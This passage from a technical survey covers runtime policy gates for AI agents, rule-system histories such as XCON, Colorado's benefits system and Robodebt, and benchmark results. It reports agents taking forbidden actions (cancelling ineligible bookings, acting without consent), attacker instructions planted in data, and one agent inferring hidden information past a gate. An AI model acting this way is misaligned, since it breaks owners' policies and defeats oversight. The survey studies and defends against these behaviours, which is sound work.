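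Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, also accepts rules that are not safety properties, such as a rule that an agent must close any file it has opened. It can check this rule only when the model tries to finish. If a file is still open then, Agent-C ends the run with an error status, but the file stays open, as one would expect from Schneider's result.

A single list is less suitable when several agents work at once, because the order of its entries does not show which event influenced which. FORGE, which first appeared in February 2026 as a policy compiler called PCAS, keeps a graph instead. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point, and an arrow leads from one point to another if the first may have influenced the second. Before an action runs, the gate follows the arrows backwards to find everything that may have contributed to it.

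Palumbo and colleagues' rule against leaks uses this graph to refuse any outgoing email that draws on both sensitive data and untrusted input. Two further rules define each condition recursively. For example, an event is influenced by untrusted input if it is such an input or depends on another event that is influenced by one. Suppose one agent reads a supplier's document and passes a summary to a second agent, which has read the salary file and tries to email someone outside the company. The gate refuses the email because the graph connects it to the supplier's document through the summary, even though the second agent never opened that document.

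FORGE cannot determine which parts of a conversation affected a model's output, so it draws an arrow to that output from every message in the history the model received. The extra arrows may block a harmless email, but leaving out a real influence may let a leak through. Within one long conversation, the graph is about as coarse as a list, since nearly everything earlier counts as an influence on everything later.

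The third approach discards the events and keeps only their consequences. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) does this by attaching security labels to files and to the agent's working memory. It is for agents that type commands into a computer's terminal, where even the present action can be hard to identify because a command that runs a script could do almost anything. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests, and records its calls to the operating system. It then applies the changes to the real file system if the policy permits the observed actions, and discards them otherwise.

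The sample rule allows an upload only if the file's content is labelled public. An agent uploads a status report, which Tether allows. The agent then overwrites the report with a confidential list of the company's servers, and Tether changes the report's label to sensitive. When the agent repeats the exact same upload command, Tether blocks it. The rule would still work if the agent passed the list through ten temporary files, because each copy keeps the label.

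Tether also overestimates influence. If a script reads one file and writes another, Tether counts this as a data flow, whether or not any data passed between them. When the agent itself reads a sensitive file, the label on its working memory rises, and none of the system's eleven kinds of action lowers it again. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean, among other properties, that the order of the rules makes no difference and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. But the proofs start from the list of observed actions. The code that produces this list, the operating system, the network proxy and several other components must also be correct, and that is a lot to trust under Anderson's third condition.

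These systems store different information. Labels record where data came from, which suits rules about leaks, but they don't record how much money has gone out. A trace contains the earlier refunds, so it could supply their total for one conversation. Either the trace or the graph would be enough for the identity rule.

### Combining the data owner's rules with the agent's

The people responsible for a company's customer database and those building its refund agent may both write rules. Monitors that only halt a program are easy to combine. Schneider points out that running two of them together enforces both policies, because either one can stop the run. But monitors that edit can interfere with each other. For example, if one rule removes the country field from orders, a later rule that keeps only orders from France cannot work.

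OBPE deals with this by fixing the order of the stages and, at each stage, applying every restriction that matches. The data owner's policy comes first in authority. A call can go ahead only if that policy permits it, and the agent's policy can then narrow the permission but never extend it. For a call that reads orders, the two might combine like this:

| | Data owner's policy | Refund agent's policy | Combined result |
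|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | from the past year | this customer's only | this customer's, from the past year |
| Most records returned | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Fields | number, amount, delivery date, address | number, amount, delivery date, card number | number, amount, delivery date |

The agent's builders asked for 100 records and the card number, and got neither. Decisions on whether to run the call at all combine in the same way: a refusal overrides a hold, and a hold overrides a permission. If allowed(S) is everything the owner's policy S would let through, and allowed(S, A) is what remains after adding the agent's policy A, then:

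allowed(S, A) ⊆ allowed(S)

Millstone and colleagues prove this, and also that the order of the rules within each policy makes no difference. Most restrictions give the same result in any order. For example, the smaller of 50 and 100 is 50 whichever comes first, and two lists have the same fields in common whichever is read first. Rules that black out parts of a text are an exception because two of them can overlap, so OBPE always runs them in one fixed sequence. In a decision table under the First hit policy, the order of the rules can change the result.

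The data owner can still widen access by adding a second permission, because calls that match either permission then become eligible. The guarantee is that the agent's builders cannot add a permission themselves.

The proofs rest on five groups of assumptions:

- The platform identifies the agent reliably, the gate sees every request and response in full, and the connector exposes every field that a rule may need.
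- A call that no owner's rule permits is refused, and the policies and other inputs stay the same while one compares their effects.
- Adding a condition to a query really narrows it. If an agent asks for orders that are "open or urgent" and the connector carelessly appends "and from France", the database may return open orders from everywhere, because the new condition applies only to the urgent ones. A connector that cannot rule this out must refuse the call.
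- Edits to outgoing data are safe. The gate may drop a field only if the receiving system then leaves the stored value alone, and each numerical limit must state which direction is stricter. A lower refund is stricter, but a lower minimum order for free delivery is more generous.
- The gate's information about the outside world stays fixed during a decision. A held call sends nothing, and a person's approval covers only the exact call that the person saw.

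The ceiling is also only as good as the owner's policy. Because it applies to each call separately, it does not limit what a model can infer by combining permitted answers. In the team's tests, one agent used the number of records returned to infer something the gate had hidden.

### Requirements that no single run can break

Suppose the shop's fraud team is secretly investigating some customers. The agent can see the investigation flag, which it needs for routing cases, but its emails must not reveal it. A customer asks about a 250-dollar refund, which a member of staff has to approve. The agent writes that the check will take two days if the customer is not under investigation, and five days if they are. Neither email mentions fraud, and either would be an acceptable answer. But a customer who knows the pattern can tell from "five days" that the shop is investigating them.

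The requirement is that the answer must not depend on the confidential flag. It compares runs with each other:

Any two runs of the agent that differ only in the flag have the same answers.

Clarkson and Schneider named requirements of this sort hyperproperties. Whether a hyperproperty holds depends on the whole set of runs, rather than on each run separately as with an ordinary property. This one is a 2-safety hyperproperty, because two finite runs are enough to show a violation.

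A gate that watches one run at a time cannot stop an agent from leaking a customer's investigation flag through its emails without also refusing acceptable behaviour. Suppose the leaking agent writes "five days" to customers under investigation and "two days" to everyone else. An agent that always writes "two days" leaks nothing, so the gate should pass its emails, including those to customers who are not under investigation. An agent that always writes "five days" leaks nothing either, so the gate should also pass its emails to customers who are under investigation. Every run of the leaking agent matches a run of one of these harmless agents, so a gate that passes both must also pass the leaking one, even if the gate can read the flag. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for AI agents: a monitor that judges single runs and never raises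 a false alarm will detect none of these violations, whatever method it uses.

A gate can even create such a leak. Blocking more runs never breaks a safety property, since fewer runs mean fewer chances for something bad to happen. Schneider shows that information flow is different, because removing some runs can leave a pattern in the rest. If the gate refuses refunds to customers under investigation and pays all the others, a refusal reveals that the customer is under investigation. The explanation that FORGE sends with a refusal can also reveal confidential information. OBPE hides the reason from the agent, but not the refusal.

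A gate can enforce a stricter rule in place of the real one. Schneider describes monitors that are said to prevent information flow as doing this. The shop could remove the flag from the records before the agent receives them, as OBPE allows, and an agent that never receives the flag by any route cannot base its answers on it. This is probably the best solution whenever the agent can do without the information. Here the agent needs the flag for routing, so the shop would have to give that job to another program or forbid the agent to email the customer after reading the flag. The second option would also block the agent that always writes "two days".

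To catch the leak itself, the shop has to compare runs. It could give a test copy of the agent the same request many times, with the flag set half the time, and see whether the answers differ. One pair of runs isn't enough because a model's answers also vary by chance. The shop can run this test before the agent goes into service, but the gate can't, because it has to decide about a single email while the customer waits.

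## The record of long-running rule systems in business and government

The proofs so far apply to a fixed set of rules, but a working organisation has to update its rules as its products, its staff and the law change. Companies and governments have done this for more than forty years, and the history of their systems shows where errors come from and how long they last. None of these systems controlled an AI agent, but whoever owns a gate will have to write, change and check rules in much the same way.

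### XCON at Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers as sets of parts that customers chose from a long list. Some orders combined parts that did not work together, and others lacked an essential part. Technical editors checked each order and wrote instructions for assembling the machine. Polit (1984) recalls in *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of AI at DEC, that this work had become a bottleneck and that many attempts to automate it had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then developed a program that did the job with rules. DEC received it in 1980 and called it XCON.

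XCON seems to have worked well. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page of course notes from Middlesex University, reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, was 95 to 98 per cent accurate, and saved an estimated 25 million dollars a year. *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of notes from the University of Auckland that draws on Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), gives DEC's own figure of about 40 million. DEC had an interest in a high number, and neither set of notes explains how the savings were calculated. If the accuracy figure held for all 80,000 orders, between 1,600 and 4,000 of them contained a mistake. DEC could often correct a mistake by shipping another part, whereas a shop may never recover a refund that its agent wrongly paid.

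The number of rules in XCON grew quickly. Polit counted about 750 at delivery, about 1,000 when DEC's own staff took over roughly a year later, and 2,500 by 1984. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the total at 6,200 and estimated that about half of the rules changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. They wrote that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change. A manager who looked only at the accuracy of the orders would not have noticed this problem.

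### Why the rules became hard to change

The Auckland notes translate one of XCON's rules into rough English. It decides whether a certain kind of disk drive can go into a cabinet, and it has 14 conditions and five actions. Several conditions describe the equipment, such as the type of disk and whether the top of the cabinet is free. But at least six are about the order of the work:

- XCON must have reached the step of mounting parts in containers.
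- It must already have dealt with all the disks on another type of connection.
- No similar disk with a controller nearer the processor may still be waiting.
- XCON must not yet have connected this disk to anything.
- It must not yet have connected the disk's controller to a disk.
- It must have filled all the disk spaces in another type of cabinet.

The refund manager can understand a row of the shop's table by reading that row, at least if no rows overlap. A person reading this XCON rule also has to know which rules run before it. Its actions mark the disk as configured and the space as taken, and other rules depend on those marks, so editing this rule can change when others fire. DEC had separated the rules from the engine, but the rules still contained a good deal of procedure, which the Business Rules Manifesto later advised against.

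Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) argue in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that developers of large rule systems usually don't specify what each rule is for, so a maintainer has to work it out from the rule's conditions and actions before changing anything.

The people who maintained XCON also needed special training. The first DEC team did not know the programming language and depended on Carnegie Mellon for about a year. DEC later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system. The technical editors knew which parts fitted together and had supplied the knowledge for the rules, but DEC still needed programmers to edit the rules.

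DEC responded by starting to rewrite XCON in a new rule language, RIME. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that the product knowledge had become too complex for one person, so DEC divided the rules into modules and each maintainer could specialise in a part of it. It is unclear how much this helped. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version while DEC was still writing it, so they could judge only its potential. The Auckland notes give 10,129 rules by September 1988, which suggests that the rewrite did not shrink the system, though the counts may be of different versions.

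Wright and colleagues built a similar system for telephone equipment at AT&T, using a language that leaves out most uses of "or" and "not". This restriction lets a program check the rules for contradictions, as with decision tables, and it often caught them before anyone ran the rules. Product experts also joined the reviews and could follow most of what they read. The system could also check a parts list that a customer had drawn up without its help, much as a gate checks an agent's tool call. The team was pleased with the results, but it was judging its own work and gave no figures for the cost of upkeep.

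Some of AT&T's products changed nearly as fast as DEC's. The team found the timing harder to handle than the amount of change, because engineers and marketing staff decided when a product would change and the rules had to be ready the same day. Systems based on law have the same difficulty. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, blame the irregular and unpredictable timing of amendments for the limited practical use of such systems.

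Rules can also keep changing even when their subject stays the same. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites the developers of one expert system who always found one more important addition to make. Menzies concludes that builders should expect their rules to be wrong in places and plan for repair from the start. The first version of a gate's rules will therefore probably miss things, even if the shop's tools and policies don't change.

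### How firms control changes now

BRMS vendors now recommend a formal process for changing rules, much like the one software teams use for code. *Governing Operational Decisions in an Enterprise Scalable Way* (IBM, 2017) explains that a company may move its policies into a BRMS and still make every change wait for the IT department's normal releases. At a later stage, business staff change the rules on their own schedule, under controls built into the BRMS. IBM's guidance is aimed at companies where hundreds of people work on thousands of rules in parallel.

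The controls divide the work into releases, each containing change activities, and give people different roles and permissions. For the shop, a release might be the spring refund policy. The refund manager, who owns the table, would open a change activity to raise the limit in R1 from 100 to 150 dollars and adjust R2 to match. A colleague would review the edit, and then somebody would run the test suite. If a test checks that a 120-dollar refund on day 10 goes to a person, it would now fail, and the manager would have to confirm that she meant to change that result. The new table would go to the gate only after these steps, with a record of who changed what.

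Permissions matter because letting more people edit rules has its own risks. BRCommunity's *Self-service Rule Maintenance for the Real World* argues that rules go out of date unless specific people are responsible for them. It also argues that if everyone can edit the rules, changes will conflict and someone will alter the wrong one.

This process would have helped with some of XCON's difficulties, since every change has an owner and a test. But the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and somebody has to supply the "right" answers. If the shop misunderstands consumer law, its rules and tests will probably contain the same mistake. IBM's process is also optional, and the book illustrates it with an invented bank, without showing how many errors real customers avoided by using it.

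### Colorado: rules that differed from the law

In 2004 Colorado introduced a system to decide who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. State programmers put the policy into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them. On paper this was the separation that BRMS vendors recommend. But according to Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, a study of automated decisions by US agencies, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. These are some of them:

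| What the system did | What the law required |
|---|---|
| Denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer whose income or assets were above certain limits | No such limits for these patients |
| Denied Medicaid to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility" | No such condition |
| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | A drug conviction counts only if the court found misuse of food stamps |
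| Ignored phone bills when working out food stamps | Phone bills count as an expense |
| Gave food stamps to college students who worked less than 20 hours a week | Such students do not qualify |

All of these rules could have passed the checks for gaps and overlaps. An unlawful income limit for cancer patients, for example, leaves no gap and doesn't have to overlap with any other rule.

The effect on claimants is harder to measure than the number of wrong rules. Citron cites a newspaper report of up to 11,000 errors a month, and estimates that the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations in all. State auditors found at least one error in 72 per cent of sampled food stamp applications and 41 per cent of sampled Medicaid cases. Some of those errors may have had causes other than the rules, such as a caseworker typing in the wrong income.

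A benefits specialist with access to the tables could have found many of the faults by reading them. The programmers lacked a specialist's knowledge of benefits, and the public could not see the encoded rules. EDS didn't test the system for mistakes in policy, and the state extended it to every county after piloting it in a few counties for only 20 days.

County caseworkers reviewed each result before it became final, but this safeguard failed. Citron blames automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. This probably played a part, and it is a warning to anyone who relies on a gate's "ask a person" outcome. But the caseworkers clearly noticed some of the errors, because they entered made-up data to get around them, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. The caseworkers could see that these results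 were wrong but had no power to correct the table. Their workarounds also left false information in the records, which would mislead anyone who later used them to check a decision.

Claimants, newspapers, a class action and federal demands for repayment brought the errors to public attention. Corrections were still slow. A newspaper reported on the cancer patients in May 2005, but the state did not fix the rule until March 2007. Claimants had trouble showing what had gone wrong in their cases because the system kept no record of the facts and rules behind a decision. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months.

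Keeping the rules in tables did help in one way, because the state issued release notes whenever it corrected the tables, and Citron could use these notes to match individual faults with the laws they broke. She warns that a system with fewer or less dramatic errors might never have attracted enough attention to be examined.

Other states had similar trouble. A class action alleged that California's system cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people because they had not completed a yearly review that the law did not require. In Texas, auditors ran six food stamp test cases through the system, and it got four wrong. Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but four failures show that the system needed earlier testing.

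Colorado still uses its system but plans to replace it. According to a brief by the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), independent assessors found in 2025 that the system's parts depended on each other much more than the state had believed. Years of quick fixes had made even small changes risky and expensive. Adapting the system to a new federal law would have cost about $60 million. The state chose instead to build a new one for an estimated $140 million to $190 million, because it judged this safer than repairing the old one. The brief relies on interviews with senior state officials, who have reason to speak well of the decision. It also describes the system as a whole, so other parts may be worse than the decision tables. Still, having separate tables in 2004 did not keep the system easy to change for twenty years.

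### Medicaid renewals: the wrong unit

A different fault appeared across the United States in 2023, after states began checking Medicaid eligibility again that spring. They had kept nearly everyone enrolled during the Covid-19 pandemic. Federal rules require a state first to try to renew each person automatically, using data it already has, such as wage records. It should send a form only to the people whose eligibility it cannot confirm from that data. Many state systems checked the household as a whole rather than each person.

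Testing each person separately matters because children usually qualify at higher incomes than adults. Suppose the limit is 138 per cent of the poverty line for adults and 200 per cent for children, and a mother and her son have an income of 160 per cent. The state can confirm from its data that the son still qualifies, so it should renew his insurance and send a form only to his mother. A system that tests the household sends a form covering both. If the mother doesn't return it, perhaps because she knows she earns too much, her son loses his insurance too.

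The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency in charge, wrote to all states about the problem in August 2023. In September it announced that 29 states and the District of Columbia had found the problem, and that nearly half a million people, many of them children, would get their coverage back.

The mistake was in an earlier step, which decided what counted as one case, so every income limit in a state's tables could have been correct. An official who read only those limits would have missed it. Each state has its own system, so whether officials could read the earlier step outside the code probably varied. In a gate for agents, the connector decides what counts as one request. If the shop's connector treated an order of five items as one refund, for example, the gate could refuse a valid request even if every row of the table was right.

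State staff, their contractors or the federal agency could have found the fault by following one family like this through the system. A test with a single adult would have passed. The fault emerged only when states were processing renewals for everybody and children who still qualified were losing coverage.

### Robodebt: a rule that officials intended

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the computer applied the rule that officials wanted, but the rule was unlawful. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared people's past welfare payments with their tax records to recover overpayments. Each payment depended on the person's actual income in that fortnight, but the tax records usually gave only a total for the year. If the person did not supply payslips, the system averaged the total over the period it covered and treated the average as the person's income in each fortnight.

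A person might have earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The system spread the earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, which came to 1,000 dollars each, and counted 1,000 dollars as unreported income in every fortnight of the second half. It then calculated a debt, which the person had to disprove, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

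A clerk who made this mistake would have affected one caseload, but the system repeated it across the country. The court that approved a class action settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at about 1.76 billion Australian dollars, claimed from some 433,000 people.

People could find this fault without reading code, because the method can be stated in one sentence. According to the Royal Commission that reported on the scheme in July 2023, government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income like this did not fit the legislation. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals began to rule against such debts. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, the government did not appeal against them, and the scheme continued. The government accepted that a debt could not rest on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it conceded a Federal Court case.

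Better testing would not have helped either, because Robodebt would have passed tests based on the officials' own idea of the right answer. People had inspected the rule and objected to it, but they could not stop it. A company that wants to rely on a readable rule layer therefore also has to decide who may suspend a rule and how to handle warnings from its lawyers.

### MYCIN and the patient with cholera

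In the government cases, the rules were wrong. Rules can also give a bad answer because they leave out something that matters, as in the example of the recalled heater. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, described an early case in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). It concerned MYCIN, a Stanford University program that used several hundred rules to advise doctors on bacterial infections.

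For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of fluid loss from severe diarrhoea long before the two weeks were up. The urgent treatment is to replace the lost fluid. MYCIN had rules about bacteria, tests and drugs, but no way to represent that a patient might die during treatment.

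MYCIN's recommendation of tetracycline for cholera looked like any other, and the drug is a reasonable choice. MYCIN had never needed to ask about fluid loss, so there was no missing fact to trigger a default or a fail-closed rule. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes MYCIN as a well-known example of a class of systems that focus on one task and often do not record the limits of their own knowledge. McCarthy expected a doctor to notice that the diarrhoea needed treatment too, but nobody is there to notice if an agent acts on the answer directly.

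Some omissions in benefits systems were easier to detect because the people affected ran into them at once. In 2005 Florida accepted benefits applications only through an online form that made applicants pick their status from a menu. The menu had no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child, although state law allowed such applications, and caseworkers could not override the form. Citron also describes a menu in New York that left out a category of abused immigrants entitled to food stamps, until a court ordered the city to correct the system.

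The declared rule space did not include these people, so a completeness check would have found nothing wrong. A "none of these" option that led to a caseworker would have helped the applicants in both states. It would not have helped the cholera patient, whose case fitted the existing categories.

### Compared with what?

Citron and the Royal Commission studied these government systems because they had gone wrong. Systems that work well for decades rarely get a law review article or a public inquiry, so we cannot use these cases to estimate an error rate for rule systems in general. XCON has the opposite bias, because it became famous as a success.

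Comparing error rates between states can give a misleading picture of a rule system's effect. Citron quotes testimony that the food stamp error rate was 6.82 per cent in Texas after the state's new system went live, against 2.96 per cent in Pennsylvania. But Texas was then using the new system for food stamps in only two counties, so most of the difference must have had other causes.

A defender of rule layers can reply that the alternatives also produce errors. Before XCON, DEC depended on technical editors who could not keep up with the orders. At AT&T, a manually prepared order for one product took 7 to 14 days to reach the factory, partly because staff had to rework invalid orders. Boyer and Mili describe welfare caseworkers who decided similar cases differently, and Citron cites research on front-line officials who make up their own policy where the official one is unclear. Such errors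 are spread across many people's work, so they are less likely to produce a scandal than 900 wrong rules in one system.

Logic that nobody can read also has a poor record. In 2016 Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed, and used a contractor's algorithm instead. Calo and Citron report in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that the algorithm reduced the care of a man with an amputation because he had no "foot problems". Agency officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked. They had missed the errors that the claimants' side found, and often lacked the expertise to detect them.

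The histories of these systems don't settle which method makes fewer mistakes, because none includes a trial that gave the same cases to a rule system, an opaque program and a group of clerks, and compared the results with answers experts had agreed on beforehand. They do suggest that written rules make errors easier to trace once somebody is looking. In Colorado, a law professor could compare a wrong rule with the statute it violated, while the Arkansas agency could not explain its own system to a judge.

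## Experiments on agents with and without a gate

Experiments on AI agents allow a direct comparison that the histories of older rule systems lack. Researchers give the same model the same tasks with and without a gate, then count the forbidden actions and the completed tasks.

### How the test beds score an agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state. If the customer asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids, the agent can pass only by refusing, even if carrying it out would please the customer.

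The test also measures reliability. Suppose an agent succeeds in c out of n trials of a task. The chance that k of those trials, picked at random, are all successes is:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The average over all tasks is called pass^k. An agent that succeeds in four of five trials of every task scores 80 per cent on pass^1, 60 per cent on pass^2 and zero on pass^5. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop's tasks was below 25 per cent.

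The test's successor, τ²-bench, has 50 tasks for an airline and 114 for a shop. It mostly scores the final result, so an agent can break a rule along the way and still score well. Palumbo and colleagues checked 1,368 shop trials without a gate and found 17 in which the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those 17 trials got full marks.

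AgentDojo tests whether an agent resists instructions that an attacker has planted in the data it reads. The agent performs tasks such as online banking and travel planning, with and without an attack. The benchmark measures the share of tasks the agent completes in each condition and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is met.

### Customer service: refused calls and finished tasks

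A gate can raise task success in customer-service tests even though it can only refuse calls, because a forbidden change to the database makes the whole task fail.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this on the airline tasks in *Reason Less, Verify More*. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, 78 per cent of the failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. The team wrote four checks that run before a change goes through. These block cancellations of bookings that don't qualify, baggage changes that break the airline's rules, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to a record the agent has not read.

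| Model and trials | Without checks | With checks | Gain in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 5 per task | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| GPT-4o mini, 15 new ones per task | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| GPT-5.2, 5 per task | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The improvement came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a check refused an action. On those, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 per cent, which could be due to chance. The model still usually failed the task after a refusal, because it had to work out what to do instead.

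The cancellation check produced nearly all the benefit. All 161 of its refusals were correct, whereas another check was right only 5 per cent of the time. This difference was not visible in the overall score, so a company that looked only at that score would have kept a rule that mostly blocked calls it should have allowed.

The gain may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks, because Reddy and colleagues chose the four checks based on GPT-4o mini's performance, and the repeat used new trials of the same 50 tasks. The checks also added little in the shop tasks, where the tools already reject most invalid requests. A gate would probably help less at a company whose payment system already rejects improper refunds.

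Palumbo and colleagues ran a larger trial of FORGE with three stronger models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model tried all 164 tasks four times with the gate and four times without, which makes 1,968 trials on each side. The written policy was in the prompt throughout. In this table, a case is one model on one task:

| Cases | Number | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE |
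|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, all | 150 | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline, FORGE refused a call | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Airline, no refusals | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Shop, all | 342 | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Shop, FORGE refused a call | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Shop, no refusals | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% |

Again, the gains came in trials where the gate blocked a call. These models recovered from a blocked call much more often than GPT-4o mini did. They completed 52 of the 68 airline trials in which FORGE blocked a call, and 108 of the 131 shop trials. Most often, the agent had acted without checking a record or getting the customer's consent. Other agents tried to cancel bookings that didn't qualify or add bags nobody had asked for. The median task took less than 7 per cent longer with the gate.

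The team translated each policy into several dozen rules, some of which are looser than the text suggests. The airline rule on consent accepts a "yes" from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even if the customer was agreeing to a different booking. The tasks are also public, and a rule about customers who booked by accident closely matches one of them, though how much this helped is unclear.

### Planted instructions: safer agents that do less

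Rules against attacks are harder to write, because the same call, such as sending an email, may be right for one task and harmful for another. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a language model write a new list of permitted calls for every task, and the gate refuses everything else. If the user wants a summary of unread messages, the list might allow the agent to read mail but not to send it.

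The list has to change as the agent learns what the task involves, and an attacker could exploit this. After each tool result, the model may propose a new list, and a solver compares it with the old one. Progent applies the new list at once if it permits nothing that the old one didn't. Otherwise somebody has to approve it, unless the owner has set the system to accept or refuse all such requests. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6 per cent of the updates needed approval.

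Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another test, Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. The solver guarantees that the list cannot grow without approval, but the first list comes from a language model and could already allow too much. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not stop attacks on the text of the agent's answer.

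Palumbo and colleagues' results on AgentDojo show a much higher price. They used GPT-4o and compared two sets of rules. The stricter set refuses every consequential call once the agent has read untrusted content. The other allows such a call if its destination came from the user or another trusted source. In every row of this table, the system also reminded the agent of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

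| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Reminder and stricter rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Reminder and rules on destinations | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The rules on destinations are clearly better than the stricter ones, because the agent completes nearly twice as many tasks with them and the difference in attack success is within the variation between runs. But the agent still completes about a quarter fewer tasks than it does with the reminder alone. Such rules can't distinguish some legitimate tasks from attacks. If a user asks the agent to pay a new supplier's emailed invoice, the account number comes from untrusted content, and the gate may block the payment.

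This is the reverse of the customer-service result, probably because the rules have different information to work with. The airline's policy defines which bookings qualify for cancellation, and the gate can look that up. No record shows whether the user would want the agent to follow an instruction in an email, so the gate has to rely on where the data came from, which is a cruder test.

### Rules written for the test

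Some of the most impressive figures come from experiments in which the rules and the test cases come from the same source. In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) tested a language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions and an enforcement action. One sample rule is triggered by a bank transfer and requires the user to confirm it if the recipient is not a family member. Other rules stop the agent, make the model reconsider its plan, or run a prepared action such as increasing a car's distance from the vehicle ahead.

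The team tried the language on three kinds of agent:

- An agent that writes and runs programs received 750 risky instructions. It tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Most of the rest were in two categories where the agent had written harmless code. Without those categories the rules caught 91 per cent. The researchers, playing the part of the user, then judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.
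- A robot agent had carried out up to 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.
- A self-driving system obeyed the traffic rules in every run of eight scenarios in which it had previously broken them or got stuck.

Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for the first two agents by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks. For the car, they took both the rules and the scenarios from the same earlier project. The experiment therefore shows that the language can express such rules and that the program applies them, but it shows little about how the agents would cope with a hazard the rules were not written for.

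A related problem arises when the rule under test also defines what counts as a violation. In another experiment by Palumbo and colleagues, a team of agents answered questions about the effects of drugs. A rule required one agent to get approval before using a US Food and Drug Administration database. The agents broke this rule 40 times in 15 trials without FORGE and never with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. But the database is public, and the researchers deliberately made approval awkward to see whether the agents could recover from a refusal.

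A properly connected gate stops every call that breaks its rules, so a count of zero violations mainly confirms that the connection works. Experiments are more informative when they measure how often the agent breaks the rules without the gate and how much work it still completes with the gate.

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, avoid this circularity by scoring the whole task. Their checks look for ordinary mistakes before each tool call, such as missing arguments, skipped steps and needless calls. Across six models, the checks did 2.8 to 7.7 points better than safety instructions in the prompt. They rescued 19.9 per cent of failed tasks, with a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. However, the team designed the checks around failures it observed in the same benchmark. Most of the team also work for Vectara, whose agent platform is one of the three the benchmark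 covers.

### OBPE: what the agent may read as well as do

Millstone and colleagues ran the most thorough trial. They work for the data company Redpanda and based the program they tested on Redpanda's production version of OBPE. They built imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests, and filled them with invented records. The 71 tasks belong to 35 groups of related scenarios.

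The team ran 17 combinations of model and safeguards on every task three times, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison uses 1,704 of these and covers four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini). The prompt always included six rules on handling data, and half of these trials also used OBPE. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change went through. The team determined all three from logs. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded whether the agent had fulfilled the request.

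| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
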